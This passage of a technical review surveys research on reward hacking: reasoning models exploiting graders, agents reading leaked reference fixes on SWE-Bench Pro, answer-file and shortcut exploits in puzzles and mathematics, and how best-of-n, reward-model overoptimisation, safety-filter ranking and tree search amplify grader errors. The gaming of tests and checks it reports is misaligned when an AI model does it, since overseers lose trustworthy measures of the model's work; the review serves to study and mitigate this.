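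The size of the effect depends on the pipeline and the test. R1-Zero's exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark was about 23 times V3's. In the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the full R1, also built from V3, had a rate only 56% higher than V3's. Other training can also limit exploitation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose post-training combines reinforcement learning with broader work on safety and helpfulness, had no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks. It is fairly safe to conclude that reasoning training often raises exploitation, since all five comparisons found an increase, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much reinforcement learning alone adds.

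### The same model at different efforts

Comparing a model with itself at different effort settings removes these differences in training. The largest effect is on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents repair real software projects. In its original version, an agent could find the reference fix in the project's recorded history. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort.

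The researchers then removed the history and restricted network access. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort, but the restrictions blocked every attempt. At extra-high effort, it solved 59.1% of tasks in the corrected environment, compared with 77.3% in the original, so leaked fixes probably account for much of the 18-point difference. All eight models in the study did worse in the corrected environment at their highest setting.

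Sol faced the same tasks at every setting, so task difficulty can't explain the trend. But agents take more steps at higher effort, so they have more chances to come across an answer. And outside a test, looking for an existing fix is ordinary engineering practice. The result is therefore better evidence that effort changes how a model searches than that it makes a model more willing to cheat.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent effect. They ran six models at low and high effort, which for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. All six exploited their settings more often at high effort, but in three cases the error bars overlapped. If effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, the chance of all six increasing would be 1 in 64. The actual chance would be somewhat higher because the models all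 faced the same settings. It is therefore believable that higher effort increases exploitation on average, though the size of the effect is uncertain for any one model.

The average also combines opposite effects. For every model, more effort reduced exploitation in at least one setting. In the sales setting, longer reasoning made the two Claude models less likely to record an invalid sale and made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to. The Claude models' exploitation rates were also highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. A little reasoning may therefore have led them to reconsider an exploit they would otherwise have used, while a larger budget gave them more chances to find or justify one.

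Research on honesty provides stronger support for reconsideration. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which honesty had a disadvantage, and found that reasoning made them more honest across model sizes and several model families. The written reasoning often predicted the final answer poorly. Deceptive answers were also less stable than honest ones, changing more easily when the researchers reworded the question or sampled again. The researchers interpret these results as showing that generating more text tends to return the model to a stable, honest default.

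Longer reasoning should also reduce grader exploitation if exploiting a grader is an equally fragile departure from a model's default, but it may not be. The dilemmas offered no test to pass, and training against a flawed grader could make the exploit the stable response. Longer reasoning might also fail to prevent an exploit because the model's reasoning already supports it. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, typically that the shortcut was an efficient way to finish the job. This fits the view that much exploitation is deliberate, although a written rationale doesn't always reveal what caused an action.

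Extra reasoning may also increase exploitation mainly in models that already tend to exploit graders. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) found that prompting for a chain of thought strengthened internal signals of exploitation in Llama and Falcon models fine-tuned on data containing a small proportion of exploits, but not in models fine-tuned only on ordinary data.

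More self-checking is not a dependable safeguard either. Sun and colleagues found that all eight models checked their own work more at higher effort on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed. On one command-line task, Sol's low-effort run passed, but the grader rejected its highest-effort run, which had reported that its output met a numerical requirement. A model's own check can therefore differ from the grader by accepting a failed solution or an exploit.

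Sun and colleagues point out that some developers implement effort settings by training models to follow effort instructions, some by penalising long responses during training, and others by cutting the reasoning off at a budget. Low and high effort may therefore be two learned styles of work, and a difference between them need not come from the additional tokens.

### Why difficulty matters

Exploitation generally increases with how hard a task is for the model attempting it. Across all the models tested on the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. One weak model, GPT-5-nano, produced 331 of the shortcuts in the harder levels. It found genuine rules for 99% of the puzzles in the easiest quarter but only 3% in the hardest quarter, where it took shortcuts on 184 of 250. GPT-5, which still solved half of the hardest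 puzzles, took only four shortcuts in the whole benchmark.

Thaman tested difficulty more directly, by making the honest work harder while leaving the exploits unchanged. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and misleading extra files. A typical honest solution needed 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploitation rose in all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 1.8%, is too small to mean much on its own but fits the pattern. Thaman argues that an exploit becomes attractive when honest work is hard enough compared with the shortcut.

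On this account, models should exploit graders less when the exploit is harder to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both task difficulty and how well the exploit was hidden. They planted answer files and programming flaws in text versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle, so that software could record when a model used one. They then made the games harder over five levels by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. For most of the five models and three games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty. In a separate test on Wordle, exploitation fell as the researchers hid the answer file more thoroughly.

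The evidence from individual games is thin because each model played each game only ten times at each difficulty. Opening the answer file counts as an exploit, even though a model might open it out of curiosity, and a weaker model could trigger a programming flaw by accident. Many cases still appear intentional, since some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and then decided to get around them.

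In another experiment with the same games, Roth and colleagues had models play Wordle ten times in a row, with every previous game kept in context. Two of the five models never exploited the game in this version. The other three often played several games before they found the answer file, but once a model had used it, it nearly always used it again. Something similar could happen within one long chain of thought, where a model that discovers an exploit once can use it for the rest of the problem.

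One clear exception in the evidence on difficulty is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which changed unit tests to contradict the task description, so that a model can pass only by violating the description. On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, another benchmark of software repairs, models exploited the tests more often when the original task was easier. The researchers suggest that a hard repair may require a good understanding of the code before even a shortcut works.

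This result is compatible with Thaman's account. Thaman made honest work harder without changing the exploits, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* a harder task could also make the exploit harder, and honest work could not pass at any difficulty. Letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests failed in *ImpossibleBench* raised their average success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised exploitation in one impossible version from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues think models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

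### Right answers reached by wrong methods

When a mathematics or science problem is meant to test a method but the grader checks only the answer, a model can exploit the grader and still answer correctly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that replace an essential step with guessing, numerical search or a formula recalled from memory. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their product. It estimated their size and tried nearby primes until a sequence matched, without using the number theory the problem was meant to require.

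A panel of language models judged that 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems contained such a shortcut, compared with 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. These figures include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among answers marked correct, GPT-4.1 had the highest share reached by a shortcut, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

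The shortcut rate rises with difficulty partly because only strong models attempted the textbook problems. When Ren and colleagues counted only the strongest version from each model family, the rate still rose substantially, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%. The judging panel also missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified and flagged 17% of the solutions the experts had considered sound. Whether a shortcut is illegitimate can itself be a matter of judgement, since a shortcut that finds the six primes is good enough for someone who needs only the primes.

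The form of the answer seems to matter as well as the difficulty. The shortcut rate was only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, but 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A model can often find an integer by guessing and checking, but a symbolic formula is harder to search for. Ren and colleagues consider the pattern suggestive but have not tested whether the form of the answer causes it.

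Some prompts ruled out shortcuts and allowed the model to say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. On a set of hard problems, the strictest of these prompts reduced the shortcut rate from 22.3% to 6.9% and overall accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The models had therefore mostly used shortcuts where they could not produce a proper solution. They can avoid shortcuts when told to, but on problems beyond their ability, they then mostly fail honestly.

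### Long chains and failed exploits

Task difficulty also confounds the link between chain-of-thought length and exploitation. Hard tasks take more tokens whether or not the model exploits the grader, so exploits would appear more often alongside long chains even if longer reasoning did not cause them. Helff and colleagues found that the shortcuts they studied were concentrated at high token counts, but the comparison of GPT-5-mini's effort settings is stronger evidence because it held the puzzles fixed.

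Exploiting a grader often takes little work, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses this to detect exploits. Its method cuts a chain of thought short at several points and forces an answer each time. A model that exploits the grader tends to reach a high reward early in the chain, because it doesn't need the rest of the reasoning. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. A larger budget can lead to more exploitation even though, on a given task, the runs that exploit the grader are shorter.

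Differences in ability complicate comparisons between models, because a weak model may attempt an exploit and fail. In *SWE-Marathon*, 15 of the 20 audited tasks had at least one attempted exploit, but none of the attempts earned reward. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models were more likely to resort to a shortcut when they couldn't solve a problem properly. GPT-4.1 did so in 64% of such cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 24%, but only 7% of GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a correct answer. GPT-4.1 would therefore look much worse in a study that counts attempts than in one that counts only successful exploits.

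The same problem affects comparisons of effort. More reasoning could increase successful exploits by making a model better at them, without making it try more often. Two results suggest that skill is not the whole explanation. Sol's attempts to look up answers rose from 9.1% to 68.2% of tasks even when none could succeed. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low effort, although 98% of its answers had valid syntax and the shortcut, a list of train names, is easier to write than a rule.

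## Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-n sampling generates n independent answers, scores them with a grader outside the model, and returns the highest-scoring one, choosing at random if several tie. The method is simple enough that most of its effects can be derived with short calculations. When a model instead weighs several approaches in one chain of thought and chooses which one to submit, outsiders can't easily measure how strongly it selects.

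### How far selection moves the policy

Suppose first that the scores are continuous, so that no two answers tie. Let u be an answer's percentile among everything the policy might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. An answer at the very top becomes n times as likely as before, and answers near the bottom almost disappear. The average logarithm of this density, taken over the selected answers, is the KL divergence from the original policy:

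KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 2.7726 − 0.9375 = 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.6052 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats for n = 100. It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 nats at 60,000 samples.

When answers tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. If 5% of answers pass a test, the system can't rank one passing answer above another, so the divergence never exceeds ln 20, or 3.00 nats. At n = 100 it is 2.94 nats. If every answer passes, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

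KL divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution of answers, but not whether the answers improve. Improvement depends on the grader's errors, which have different effects when the grader gives a pass/fail result than when it gives a graded score.

### Resampling until something passes

Let p be the chance that a sample is correct and passes the test, and h the chance that it is a false positive, such as an exploit. All other samples fail. The system returns a passing answer at random, or nothing if none passes. Every passing answer comes from the same mixture, so the one that the system returns is a false positive with probability

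h / (p + h)

This share doesn't depend on n. More samples only raise the chance that at least one passes, which is 1 − (1 − p − h)ⁿ. The table extends the earlier example of a hard task, with p = 2% and h = 3%.

| Samples | Correct answer | False positive | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 95% |
| 16 | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| 100 | 40% | 60% | under 1% |

The system can also stop at the first answer that passes, because later passes are no more likely to be correct. In this example, that takes 20 draws on average. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget at about the same accuracy, in simulations based on measured results for programming-contest problems.

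Iyengar's general formula also covers tests that reject some correct answers. These rejections lower p but not h, so they waste samples and raise the share of false positives. A proof checker accepts no false proofs, so h is zero and its wrongful rejections only waste samples.

A test with low error rates can still limit accuracy severely when the policy rarely answers correctly. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a given pass rate, the accuracy lost to an imperfect test shrinks linearly as J rises, where J is one minus the sum of the test's two error rates. The same J sets the strength of the training signal when a grader errs at random. The test in the table accepts every correct answer and only 3.1% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.97. Yet 60% of the answers it accepts are wrong, because the policy writes 49 wrong answers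 for every correct one.

### Weak models, hard tasks and abstaining

The ceiling can prevent a weak model from catching up with a strong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* by selecting programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then judging them with much larger sets of tests. Of the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong for weaker models. Even with unlimited samples, several models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

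Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result, that the tests miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes. On HumanEval, the chance that a wrong program passes rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because strong models make far fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. False positives then make up 12% of its passing programs. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time and has 31% of its wrong programs pass, they make up only 3%. The strong model loses this advantage on tasks it usually fails. If it solved a task 2% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs still passed, 94% of its passing programs would be wrong.

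Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm false positives can do, such as a hidden bug in deployed software. They valued a correct program at 1, no program at 0 and a false positive at −c. With c = 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even with free computation. When c was high enough, the best limit was zero, meaning the model should not attempt the tasks.

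On any single task, however, an intermediate limit on attempts is never best, because a passing answer is worth (p − c·h)/(p + h) on average, whatever the number of attempts. If this value is positive, more attempts always help, and if it is negative, the system should abstain. With c = 4, an attempt is worthwhile only if more than 80% of passing answers are correct.

The best limit was a small number because one limit covered tasks of different difficulty. Easy tasks produce a pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where false positives are more common. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 80% and h = 1%, and the other half are like the one in the table. The share of passing answers that are false positives rises from about 5% with one attempt per task to 31% with 100 attempts, although the share of false positives on each task is the same. A limit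 on attempts is therefore a crude way to abstain on hard tasks. A system could do better by treating repeated failure as evidence that a task is hard and giving less weight to late passes.

Abstaining also means giving up some correct answers. In Iyengar's study, a language model checked a software agent's patches before submission. With one attempt per task, submitting only patches rated above 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of blocking wrong patches. Someone for whom a wrong patch would do serious damage might still prefer the stricter system.

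Adding judges raises the ceiling only if it increases the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. Iyengar compared the verdict of one judge, chosen at random from a pool of eight language models, with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger relative increase. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistake, and accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the extra calls improved accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

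Majority voting among the answers needs no grader, but it has a similar limit. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems, voting accuracy stayed near 43% with up to 10,000 samples, although the samples included a correct answer for 98% of the problems.

### The winner's curse

With a graded score, more samples can also change the kind of error the system selects. The top-scoring answer among many is usually a good one that the grader also overrates. Auction theorists call this the *winner's curse*. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has likely overestimated it.

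Because of the winner's curse, the top score tends to overestimate the selected answer's quality, but this does not necessarily make the answer worse. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and grader error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then quality and half is error. The top-scoring answer has an expected score of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25 when chosen from 16 answers, and 3.55 and 1.77 when chosen from 100, so both the overestimate and the quality grow with the number of answers.

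Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on answers in which longer ones are always better. The model may learn to give longer answers higher scores without limit, and a search for the highest score will then find answers that are far too long.

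When a system picks the highest-scoring answer from enough samples, its accuracy approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. If it instead picks any answer that passes a pass/fail test, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among all those that pass. Either limit can be higher. Iyengar compared the two methods using Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score reached 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, choosing by Weaver score reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% obtained with a single judge.

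### Early evidence of a decline

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first uses of best-of-n for mathematics. The researchers trained a verifier to predict whether a solution to a school-level word problem would reach the right answer, then used it to rank new solutions. With 100 solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions and then fell. The researchers suggested that the larger search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

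They also found that letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer partly solved the problem. Voting makes it less likely that a single overrated solution determines the answer. It worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

Gao and colleagues then measured the decline systematically. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, standing in for true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences and optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the following formulas fitted the gold score R well:

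Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and β measures how strongly errors lower it later. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β·exp(α/β − 1).

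Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. In a made-up case with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score rises from 0 with one sample to a peak of 1.00 at about 147 samples, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000. The fall is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

The curves average over many prompts, so they don't show how erratic the results are on individual ones. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

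Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data led to better gold scores. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly the two methods optimise. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

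The gold standard was a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between human ratings and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the formulas may fail for policies capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately. Current reasoning models are far more capable than the ones they tested.

### Whether true reward must fall

More recently, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) treated the decline as a general law in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calling their main theorem the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". They define the *hacking threshold* as the setting (n in best-of-n) beyond which stronger selection lowers true reward, even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

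The theorem states something weaker than its title. As selection becomes stronger, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. This allows four regimes:

- True reward keeps improving.
- It improves and then declines, which is the reward hacking regime.
- It declines and then improves, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking.
- It declines from the start.

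Only two of the four regimes end in a decline. For very large n, the result depends on the top of the score range. Enough samples will improve the result if higher scores there still tend to mean better answers, but it will eventually decline if they tend to mean worse ones.

Khalaf and colleagues claim a single turning point for any bounded true reward, but even this is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 80th and 95th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.95th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer in 15% of runs with one sample, 51% with ten, 14% with 100, 47% with 1,000 and under 1% with 10,000, so the success rate peaks twice. The proof relies on a result about sign changes that requires a fixed function, but applies it to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward has at most one turning point as the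 score rises. That is plausible for a reward model with a single weakness, but less so for one with several.

Khalaf and colleagues propose two ways to avoid excessive selection. One is *soft best-of-n*, an existing method that picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). All answers are equally likely at λ = 0, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.8, so a small and possibly spurious lead doesn't guarantee selection.

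The other is HedgeTune, an algorithm that chooses n or λ using a sample of answers with known true rewards, perhaps from an expensive judge. A small increase in n moves probability from answers below the percentile exp(−1/n) to answers above it, which is the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. HedgeTune finds the n at which the true reward gained above this point equals the true reward lost below it. If true reward has several turning points as n changes, HedgeTune could return the wrong one. Using the same data to estimate true reward at every n would avoid this.

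In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy agree with the true reward except on the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where higher scores meant worse answers. With about 50 samples or more, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In experiments with trained reward models, tuning λ also kept true reward near its peak in runs where it would otherwise have declined. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

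### Penalising unusual answers

HedgeTune limits selection equally for all answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model, on the theory that its scores are least reliable for those answers. This method, called *caution*, is a form of *pessimism*, which means judging an uncertain option by a low estimate of its value.

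Caution uses a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers than on familiar ones. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score for each answer and returns the answer with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues trained the small network on answers to problems from GSM8K, the set of word problems that Cobbe and colleagues introduced. They then drew up to 512 answers per problem from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives peak accuracy and accuracy with 512 samples. "Caution alone" ignores the reward model's score and returns the most familiar answer.

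| Benchmark | Reward model alone: peak, 512 samples | With caution: peak, 512 samples | Caution alone: peak, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline. Accuracy at 512 samples was still 1.5 points below its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement with more samples as monotonic. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Caution alone did better than the combined score on both less familiar benchmarks, so the reward model's scores made selection worse there.

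Pessimism works only if bad answers with high scores are unusual. It can reject a correct but unusual solution, and it would probably miss an exploit that reinforcement learning had already made common in the policy's answers.

### Ranking the answers that pass a safety filter

Many systems combine the two kinds of grader. A safety model first rejects answers it judges harmful, and a reward model then ranks the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines what happens to the harmful answers that the filter misses. Here p is the chance that an answer is safe and accepted, and h is the chance that it is harmful but accepted. If the system chose at random among the accepted answers, the harmful share would stay at h/(p + h). Ranking can raise or lower that share, depending on which answers the reward model scores highest.

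Wachi and colleagues prove that if the harmful answers that the filter accepts are sufficiently over-represented among the highest reward scores, the chance of returning one approaches certainty as the number of samples n grows, however rarely the filter errs. In a simulation, 1% of answers were harmful but accepted, and their reward scores varied much more widely than those of safe answers. The system returned a harmful answer in about 2% of runs with one sample and in more than 99.9% of runs with 8,192 samples.

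The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to identify the harmful ones. With the Beaver reward model, the harmful share of returned answers rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. Both models ranked the same filtered answers, so the ranking alone explains the difference. With 256 samples, only 1.6% of returned answers were harmful and had no safe alternative that passed the filter. In the other harmful cases, the reward model ranked a harmful answer above an available safe one.

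Wachi and colleagues also tested a pessimistic rule that limits how strongly the system can favour any group of accepted answers. Its bound on the harmful share doesn't grow with n, but the rule can't remove harmful answers that the filter lets through. With Beaver, it kept the harmful share closer to that of random choice. With Skywork, the harmful share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% under ordinary ranking, because the rule also weakened a preference that happened to favour safe answers. A developer would therefore need to test a particular filter and reward model together, since the accuracy of each doesn't predict the result.

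These results assume that the system draws complete answers independently. Wachi and colleagues suggest that a search which repeatedly steers generation towards high scores could amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

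## Choosing at every step: tree search and action selection

Tree search applies a grader to partial solutions instead of finished answers, and an agent system can similarly grade each proposed action. The grades then influence what the policy writes next, so an early grading error can affect the rest of the attempt.

### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

A *process verifier* scores a partial solution. Some process verifiers predict whether the latest step is correct. Others predict the partial solution's *value*, which is the chance of reaching a correct answer if the policy continues from that point. These predictions can differ, since a valid algebraic step may not help solve the problem. Developers can train a value model without human labels by letting the policy finish each partial solution several times and recording how often it succeeds.

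*Beam search* extends a fixed number of partial solutions in parallel. In one experiment in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search holds four partial solutions, and the policy proposes twelve next steps for each. The verifier scores all 48 results, and the search keeps the best four and discards the rest. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The search never returns to a discarded solution, so it can't recover if the verifier scores every promising one too low in the same round.

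*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) keeps the whole tree and can return to earlier branches. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, divide each round into four phases:

- Select: the search moves down the tree to a partial solution at its edge, favouring branches with high average scores but also trying neglected ones.
- Expand: the policy proposes new steps from there.
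- Roll out: the policy continues from a new step to a finished solution, which the verifier scores.
- Back up: the search adds this score to the average of every step on the path.

If a branch has averaged 0.6 over four visits and the fifth scores 0.1, its average falls to 0.5, and the next round may explore another branch.

### Why more search often stops helping

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on competition mathematics, using a PaLM 2 model and budgets of up to 256 answers. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search's accuracy declined as the budget grew. On the third and fourth levels, it stayed ahead of best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems.

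Snell and colleagues suspected that the search was exploiting the verifier. Some solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, a simplified form of MCTS that simulates a few steps ahead before scoring, generally performed worst with the same amount of computation.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports a similar reversal with two 7-billion-parameter models. On the MATH benchmark, beam search beat independent sampling when each produced one finished solution per problem. With 32 solutions per problem, beam search found at least one correct solution for fewer problems than independent sampling did. The gap was about 20 percentage points when a value model guided the search and nearly 30 with a step checker. In 77% to 89% of the value-guided failures,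 the search had generated partial solutions that could still have led to a correct answer but discarded them all.

These figures measure pass@k, which fully reflects the loss of variety but not the difficulty of picking the correct solution at the end. Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but tree search generated considerably more tokens. The verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with final correctness near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search therefore relied on the verifier at steps where it was less accurate, while best-of-n needed its scores only at the end.

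A better verifier can make wider search worthwhile. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two graders. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable the policy finds its own text, and the other was a trained process verifier. Widening the search from one to four partial solutions changed the accuracy of three models by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points with perplexity, and by +3.4, +6.2 and +8.9 points with the trained verifier. They also derived a limit on the number of candidates worth comparing at each step:

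n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Here Δ is the average score advantage of a correct candidate and σ is the typical size of the verifier's random error. When Δ is twice σ, the limit is about eight candidates.

The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes exactly one correct candidate however many the search draws, so the share of correct candidates shrinks as the pool grows. If each candidate instead has a 10% chance of being correct and Δ equals σ, the formula's limit is two candidates, yet the highest-scoring of 16 would be correct 34% of the time. Purely random scoring errors can't make selection worse than choosing blindly. The two losses with perplexity could be chance, given their wide error bars, but if they are real, perplexity must have tended to rank wrong steps above correct ones.

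The verifier's training also matters. With twelve proposals per partial solution, the verifier from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* scored 4.9 points higher than a value model trained only on final outcomes. DeepSeek gave up on process rewards and MCTS while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes this partly to reward hacking and partly to the huge number of possible continuations, though it acknowledges that MCTS can help at inference if a good value model already exists.

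### How selection adds up over many steps

The simplest form of step-by-step selection is blockwise best-of-n, which Mudgal and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, introduced for text. The policy writes n short continuations, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the policy continues from there. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that

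KL ≤ (expected number of selections) × (ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The second factor is how far each best-of-n selection moves the policy, measured by KL divergence. With continuous scores, choosing the best of eight complete answers moves it 1.2 nats. Choosing the best of eight actions at each of 50 turns can move it up to 60 nats. A system would need to sample about 4 × 10²⁶ complete answers to move the policy that far with one selection.

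Repeated selection is powerful because it can assemble a sequence that the policy would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a solution needs five particular steps in a row, and the policy proposes each with a 10% chance. A single attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing all five, and eight complete attempts raise the chance to only 0.008%. If the system instead draws eight proposals at every step and always selects the right one when it appears, the chance is 6%. The same arithmetic applies to a five-step exploit if the verifier selects each of its steps.

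The shift is at most 60 nats. Agents often propose near-duplicates, and if all eight proposals are the same command, selecting among them changes nothing. A trajectory that ends early also involves fewer selections.

As with a single selection, the size of the shift doesn't measure harm. A verifier that prefers the tidier of two equivalent commands could move the policy by many nats without changing any results, while raising the chance of an exploit from 1% to 100% takes only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

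### Small value errors and backtracking

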